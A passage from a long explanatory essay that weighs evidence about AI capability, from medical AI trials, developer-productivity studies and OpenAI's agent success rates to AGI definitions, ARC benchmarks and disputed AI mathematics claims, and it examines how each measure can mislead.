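A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost $62 million and ended without being used to treat patients. The university's auditors examined contracts and spending and expressly gave no opinion on how well the system worked, though reports often cite the project as proof that Watson didn't work. The system had lost its connection to patient records when the hospital changed its record software. The project may have failed mainly for reasons other than the quality of Watson's advice, whereas the STAT documents are evidence of a weakness in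 the cancer advice itself. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

### Radiologists after 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, while using hundreds of AI models. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, but he still thought he had been right about the direction.

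In a study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Most of the approved programs look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything abnormal. Cheaper, faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. So staff numbers alone can't show whether the software reads a given kind of image better than a person.

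The best trial evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with ordinary scores, and two read those with the highest scores.

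With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms hardly rose, from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent of women. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings, often because the screening missed them. Their results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

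The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if the top of that interval stayed below 1.20, and it did. Microsoft's translation study had no such margin. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this program can safely do much of what two did before, at least in a Swedish screening service with experienced readers. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. It also didn't test the program on its own, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram.

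Hinton's advice would have been harmful if medical schools had followed it. But a hospital that ignored screening software because his forecast failed would now be giving up a large saving in specialists' time.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The Swedish radiologists used AI for a fixed step in their work. Programmers use it much more freely, and in 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether it saved them time. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and received $150 an hour.

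Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. At these rates, a task that would take two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken 96.

The developers spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, less than half of which they accepted. They also knew their projects extremely well. Much of what makes a change acceptable in a mature project, such as how its maintainers like things done, is not written down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's own benchmark, so a model could complete many hour-long test tasks and still slow down an expert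 working on a familiar project.

This result came from 16 developers using early 2025 tools, and METR warned at the time against extending it to other developers or later models, but people now often quote it as if it described AI coding in general. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect.

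In the newer study, between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. This had been much less of a problem in the first study. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thinks the true saving was larger and regards its estimates as weak evidence of how large. The finding that has lasted best is that people who use a tool all day can be wrong even about whether it saves them time, so a survey of satisfied users can't replace measuring how long the work takes.

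### Agents inside an AI company

By October 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were completing 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, double the rate in March. The rate varied greatly between kinds of work, according to OpenAI and the Russian technology site iXBT's report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without help |
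|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run has a clear signal to watch, but code that serves a model to millions of users has to work with a lot of other code, and a mistake may not show until later. Work can also look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

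These are the company's own measurements. In its September report, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If unclear outcomes are more often failures, leaving them out raises the rate. Outsiders can't check, because they have neither the tasks nor the classifier's verdicts. (Anthropic did let METR examine its research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

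According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. This effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and the agents succeed at 79 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other. If the easier kind grows from a tenth to four tenths of the total, overall success rises from 30 to 47 per cent even though the agents haven't improved. But OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would instead hide some real improvement.

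An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Let *t* be the time a task takes a person, *p* the agent's chance of success, and *c* the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time with the agent is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*, which is shorter than *t* whenever

*c* < *p* × *t*

Delegating a three-hour task at a 46 per cent success rate saves time if instructing and checking take less than about 83 minutes. At 25 per cent, the limit is 45 minutes. This assumes that checking catches every failure. The same calculation may explain how METR's developers could lose time with a fairly capable model. They knew the code so well that *t*, the time to do the task themselves, was small, and they were so particular that *c*, the time spent instructing and checking, was large.

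The agents made few of the decisions about which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in OpenAI's September figures, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some people working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher still trusted his own sense of which ideas were worth pursuing but was not at all confident that this advantage would last.

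### Tests of judgement and of paid work

METR tried to measure judgement more directly in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Both results can be true if a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use.

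Unlike chess results, scores like these depend on the judges' taste. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The scores are still worth having, because developers can train a model far more easily on problems with automatic checks than on problems where experts have to argue over the answer, and progress on the automatically checked problems may not carry over to the others.

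Working out what someone wants is a more ordinary kind of judgement. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is relevant to how failures should be counted. Naam adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks. That adjustment is fair when measuring how well the agent solves problems, but too generous when measuring how well it does the job, because a good employee would have asked what an ambiguous request meant.

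The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent's work is good enough to sell. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, games and data analysis. The typical project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

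The best agent at the launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. By early 2026 the best published score was about 4 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts or amateurish work. The agents did better at editing audio, making images and writing reports. Models have improved a great deal since those results, so 4 per cent is not a reliable figure for the end of 2026.

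The score is also a weaker measure of office work than the index's name suggests, because so many of the projects are visual. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. In other ways the index is easier than a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, and the agents didn't have to find work or negotiate a price.

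### Ability or institutions

People who think AI is already capable of much more than it is used for can fairly reply that hospitals and companies change slowly, whatever a machine can do. MYCIN's lack of a connection to patient records is an old example. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that even a record result on METR's tests won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

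In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. In the trial behind that decision, it caught 87 per cent of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those who didn't. The maker accepted liability for the system's diagnoses, and from 2021 doctors had a billing code for this kind of test. But Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims under that code by June 2023 in a large database of US insurance claims, though tens of millions of people in the country have diabetes. Clinics still had to buy a camera, train staff and arrange follow-up appointments, which probably explain the low use better than poor accuracy does.

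Distrust of a system sometimes reflects real limits in its ability. If a tenth of its answers are wrong and a company can't tell which, the company has to check them all. An insurer may refuse to cover a system because the insurer has seen its error rate.

The clearest evidence comes from settings where institutional obstacles are weak. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had no regulator or union to satisfy and judged only the files, so the AI failed there because it lacked the ability. METR's developers were free to use AI on half their tasks and had confidence in it, but it slowed them down. OpenAI has a strong incentive to hand its research to its own agents, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October at list prices. New security rules after the July break-in at Hugging Face restricted some of that work, but they don't explain why agents succeeded three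 times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code.

Where the obstacles are strong, an employer can run the system silently alongside its staff. For a month, say, the software would decide every case, including the incomplete and confusing ones, but nobody would act on its decisions. The employer would then compare both sets of decisions with how the cases turned out. If the software did as well as the staff, caution or liability would be a more likely reason for not using it. If it did badly, changing the liability rules wouldn't help. However, a silent run can't show how well the system gathers information, because the system sees only the answers to questions the staff thought to ask.

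## Ability across many domains: definitions and measures

A silent run can show that software is ready for one job, but showing that a machine is generally intelligent requires testing it on many kinds of task and deciding how to combine the results. Researchers long hoped to avoid this by finding one task that only a general intelligence could do, and many thought chess was that task.

### Chess without general intelligence

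In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. This was a reasonable guess given how people play. A grandmaster can't check millions of positions, so he has to judge which few moves matter, and people use that kind of judgement far outside chess.

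IBM's Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 without ability across many domains. It was a supercomputer that owed its speed to 480 special chess chips. Its ordinary processors searched the first few moves of each line of play, and the chips searched further. At the end of a line, a chip scored the position with an evaluation function, a formula that added and subtracted points for about 8,000 features, such as an exposed king. Deep Blue then chose the move with the best score, assuming the opponent made the best replies. It typically looked about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and much further along lines full of checks and captures.

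Speed alone was not enough for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. It lost their first match, in 1996, despite examining 100 million positions a second, 33 million times as many as he did, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. For the return match, IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which the team could now adjust between games. Deep Blue won the six-game match by one point.

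After Deep Blue's 1996 match, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His guess had failed because a machine can have one ability without the others that go with it in people. A human world champion must have an excellent memory and great powers of concentration, which would help in many other jobs, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

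Some people still hope to find a single task that requires general intelligence. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language is one, because a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, brain damage can destroy speech but leave the ability to play chess and do mathematics intact. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean separation between language and other abilities. That would explain why they can attempt so many more tasks than Deep Blue, but it doesn't show how well they do each one.

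### Moravec's paradox

Deep Blue could play chess against Kasparov but couldn't move its own pieces, so one of its engineers sat at the board and moved them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

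Moravec's explanation was that animals evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and walk without noticing how much computation it takes. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people may find it hard because they are bad at it, not because it needs more computation. Data may also be part of the explanation, since the web holds a vast amount of text but almost no record of what people's hands feel when they tie a shoelace.

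The paradox has exceptions. Machines now recognise faces and transcribe speech well, though both were among the hard tasks in 1988. But a similar pattern appears even in systems that work mainly with text. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems in eight areas. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest. The weakest included planning actions and object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, which babies acquire in their first year.

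### Measuring how fast a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

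value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Value* is how much the tester cares about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. *Priors* are the share of the solution the system contained before learning. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning, measured on the same scale. *Difficulty* is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the best answer to the practice problems supplies. The full formula combines these quantities and averages the result over all tasks and over the different courses of training that lead to the required skill.

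Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a game. Skill and value are both set to 1, difficulty is 0.5, and each learner has priors of 0.1. One needs 0.15 of experience and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15), or 2. The other needs 0.9 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. They play equally well, but by this measure the faster learner is four times as intelligent on this task. Deep Blue would score close to zero because its engineers had built nearly the whole solution into it.

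Chollet measures the information in a solution by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method exists for finding that program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. As a practical substitute, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same kind, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of the games on which GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with different harnesses.

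| Test | Released | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% in a 2020 contest | 75.7% by OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | 84.6% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with the Standard harness |

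The first ARC test stayed hard for about five years and the second for 11 months, while the third lost most of its difficulty in six months. In all three cases, low scores did not show a lasting limit of language models.

It is less clear that the models had become efficient learners in Chollet's sense. His formula divides skill by priors and experience, but an ARC score measures only the skill a system reached. Chollet wrote that nobody should be able to practise for such a test, yet OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and developers can generate endless similar ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the tests measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. The games of ARC-AGI-3 differ a good deal from the earlier grid puzzles, so success on both is better evidence than success on either alone.

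Chollet sets a demanding standard for calling a machine more intelligent than people. The machine must need less experience than they do to reach a fixed level of skill that both can reach, given the same range of tasks and similar starting knowledge. A machine that outperformed every living mathematician would not meet this standard unless it had also learned from less mathematics than they had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this, though it accepts that learning quickly is one sign of intelligence.

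### Levels of performance and breadth

Other researchers prefer to measure what a system can do, regardless of how it learned. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates performance on five levels and separately records whether a system is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early language program |
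| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 the best chatbots were only "emerging" AGI. The top level for a general system is superintelligence, which requires outperforming every human on a wide range of tasks.

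Rating Deep Blue below "superhuman" is reasonable, because it beat the world champion by only one point in six games, which is thin evidence of being better than everyone. DALL-E 2's rating is harder to defend. Above the lowest level, the percentiles are supposed to refer to people who have the skill. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but most people can't draw and so shouldn't count in the comparison.

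They also don't say what share of tasks counts as "most", only that they expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They grade it in steps instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

The scheme requires more breadth than the word "competent" suggests. No person is as good as the median professional at translation, accountancy, anaesthetics and most other skilled work. A competent AGI would therefore be skilled in far more fields than any individual, even though its performance in each would be ordinary.

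### Ten abilities of an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score.

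| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for learning and retaining new information. This is a *jagged profile*, meaning very high ability on some tasks and low ability on others that people find no harder. These scores are of little use for judging the much newer models of late 2026.

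The scale stops at 100 per cent, so it can't identify a superhuman system. A model that does school mathematics perfectly and one that proves famous conjectures both get 10 for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure what educated people can commonly do, not their combined expertise. They publish example tasks that anyone can try on a model, but the totals aren't based on giving the same tasks to a sample of adults.

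### A profile instead of a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare AI systems with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Testers would keep the tasks private, have an independent party check the results, and give people the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school.

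The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on anything, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They have published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

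A system at the middle of this scale, just above the human median on all ten faculties, would fall below the median on fewer faculties than most people do. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, but it is still well below half. The 99th percentile is less impressive for specialist skills, since the sample would contain few specialists.

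The four proposals would therefore apply the word "superhuman" to different machines, or to none.

| Proposal | People compared | What would count as superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | People learning the same tasks from similar starting knowledge | Reaching the same skill with less experience |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill | Outperforming every human, on one task or on a wide range |
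| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Nothing, because the scale ends at human level |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Not defined; the highest profile is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties |

### Adding up an uneven profile

Suppose people score 100 on each of five abilities, and a system scores 200, 200, 200, 10 and 10.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
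| Mean | 124 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 |
| Abilities on which it beats people | 3 of 5 |

Citing the same test, a company could announce that the system is 24 per cent better than people, and a critic could reply that it is a tenth as good. The mean also depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. Splitting one of the strong abilities into two tests, each with a score of 200, raises the mean to 137, while splitting a weak one lowers it to 105.

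Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The geometric mean lowers the overall score more for such gaps, but a single zero makes the whole result zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories. Fourati replaces that zero with a tiny number and gets an overall score of 16 for GPT-5.

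The number that replaces a zero score strongly affects the geometric mean. With the scores above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, and replacing it with a hundredth gives 39. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its ordinary mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54. Fourati prefers an average over a range of means, from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 24 per cent. He notes that this is close to the 18 per cent GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. The match is weak support for his measure, since the two scales have no common unit.

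Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability's score at 100, which removes part of the problem. The system in the example then scores 100, 100, 100, 10 and 10, with a mean of 64, and the mean can reach 100 only if every score does. Their average can therefore mislead people about how close a system is to AGI, but not about whether it has got there. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses no average. It takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and sets a pass mark for every family.

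Which summary to use depends on the claim. Someone who says a system is superhuman at many things needs only a list of those things. A company that can send each task to whichever person or program does it best should look at the separate scores, weighted by how much of each task it has. If one job needs all five abilities, the two scores of 10 may make the other three useless, so the minimum is a more accurate summary. A claim of superintelligence, which covers virtually all cognitive domains, requires a pass mark in each of them. A regulator worried about hacking should look at the hacking score, since a system that is bad at unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday, may still be dangerous.

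Tools or people can sometimes fill a gap in ability, as a notebook does for a bad memory, and it helps if users know where the gap is. Suppose two systems are each right 90 per cent of the time. If one fails only when a document contains a table, its users can just check the tables, but if the other's mistakes follow no visible pattern, its users have to check everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about current models, whose performance can change with small differences in wording or formatting. People are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) notes that competent adults often compensate for their weaknesses, as when a student who puts off work tries harder after a bad mark.

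### LeCun's seventeen-year-old

In his post about driving, LeCun argues from a gap in machines' range of abilities, and he adds that cats too can do things robots can't. His argument is also close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because he compares a teenager's 20 hours of practice with companies' billions of hours of driving data.

One reply NDTV printed was that the teenager has had 17 years of training. Those years count as experience, but at 16 waking hours a day they come to about 100,000 hours, and even one billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. The contrast is less stark than these figures suggest, because Chollet counts only information that is relevant and new, and most recorded driving is uneventful. The teenager also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for seeing and moving. In Britain, learners typically need closer to 70 hours than 20 before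 they pass, and new drivers everywhere crash unusually often.

Another reply was that superhuman self-driving cars already exist. The best evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver, in four American cities, with human driving in the same areas. The Waymo cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the distance was too short for a useful comparison of deaths. The researchers work for Waymo, but US rules require the company to report crashes, so outsiders can check part of the result.

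That is good evidence for the places where these cars operate, but they are at level 4 on the industry's scale, which means they can drive themselves only in certain places and conditions. LeCun was writing about level 5, which has no such limits. The program that drives Waymo's cars also can't prove theorems, and Claude wasn't built to drive, so neither shows that one system can do both. A claim about breadth has to be about a single system, so a fairer test of LeCun's point would be to give a general model 20 hours of driving lessons in a simulator and see how well it drove.

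Researchers disagree about whether physical and sensory abilities belong in a definition of intelligence. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but don't require them for AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately omit six physical or sensory abilities from the longer list of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under "generation" but don't cover touch or smell in detail.

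Excluding physical skills answers LeCun's example of robots more easily than his example of cars. A machine can easily turn a steering wheel, but the hard part of driving is predicting what a cyclist or a child at the kerb will do next, which is a cognitive skill by any of these definitions. However, blind people can't drive and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it, so a machine's failure to drive proves little about its intelligence unless we know why it failed.

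### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* Comment that current language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They describe three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The first is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third, which they call superhuman, is revolutionary scientific discovery. They consider the first two met and say that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since few people ever achieve it.

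Much of their case is that models should be judged by the same standards as people. They argue that no person is perfect or can do everything, that people also have false memories, and that we credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models provide. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The two players are equally good at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner showed more intelligence in getting there.

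Chen and colleagues call it biased to require a body for general intelligence, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated through synthesised speech. Two commenters on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objected. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues themselves define general intelligence by what humans can do, so they can't easily dismiss requiring a human ability as human bias. Will Conner replied that people who stress the body usually mean that an intelligent being must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did.

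The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when combined with what else we know. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that someone has filled the shop with convincing imitations. Similarly, if we know that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text, we should ask for more evidence from it than from a person. This justifies a stricter test, but not rejecting all tests.

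Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, comes close to such a refusal. He argues that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. He would accept evidence of general intelligence only if the known mechanism couldn't fully account for what a system does. That rule would exclude any machine whose makers understood it completely, and presumably people too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

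Of the critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus present the most evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't establish it. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. A score for agreement would have missed this weakness in the models' judgement. They also cite small economic gains from AI, but this is weaker evidence because companies can be slow to use a capable system.

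*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The difference between the terms also helps explain how Hendrycks and colleagues could give GPT-5 only 57 per cent a few months before Chen and colleagues declared that general intelligence had arrived. Chen and colleagues focus on a system's strongest abilities and excuse its gaps, since every person has some, while Hendrycks and colleagues look for gaps in abilities that nearly all educated adults share.

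Memory is the hardest case for both. Another Daily Nous commenter, David Duffy, compared language models to people who can't remember earlier conversations because of neurological conditions, and doubted that such people lack general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test. He would have scored close to zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, as GPT-5 did. It would be absurd to say he had no general intelligence, but he needed others to care for him for the rest of his life.

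## Claims outsiders can check and claims they cannot: mathematics and AI research in 2025 and 2026

Claims about machine intelligence seem easiest to settle in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong and anyone with the training can examine it. People still have to establish what a system has proved and whether somebody else had already proved it.

### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that listed these problems as open. He replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Weil, who had been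 wrong to call the problems unsolved, deleted the post.

The searches were still useful, because an old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had described an earlier find of this kind more accurately when he called the model superhuman at literature search. Even that claim lacks a proper human baseline, because the model had outdone Bloom, who looks after more than a thousand problems, but nobody had asked specialists in each field to do the same search.

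Weil's claim lasted only days because anyone could read the papers that GPT-5 had found. But its failure was a poor predictor of later AI results. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede report that an AI system disproved a conjecture by Erdős in May 2026 that had been open for 80 years.

### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published papers showing that the flow does break down in some of the equations for fluids pushed by a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced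 the same day that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that includes an outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

A "forced version" may count as the prize problem itself, because the Clay Institute's official description accepts an example of breakdown with an outside force if the force is smooth and fades quickly enough with distance and time. De Toffoli and Duede describe OpenAI's result as a proof of the prize problem. To judge that claim, a reader has to compare the exact conditions in OpenAI's theorem with those in the official description. In November, Hindustan Times still counted only one of the seven problems as solved, the Poincaré conjecture.

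The two teams also argued over credit. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Mathematicians can check the papers, but not what the two men said in private.

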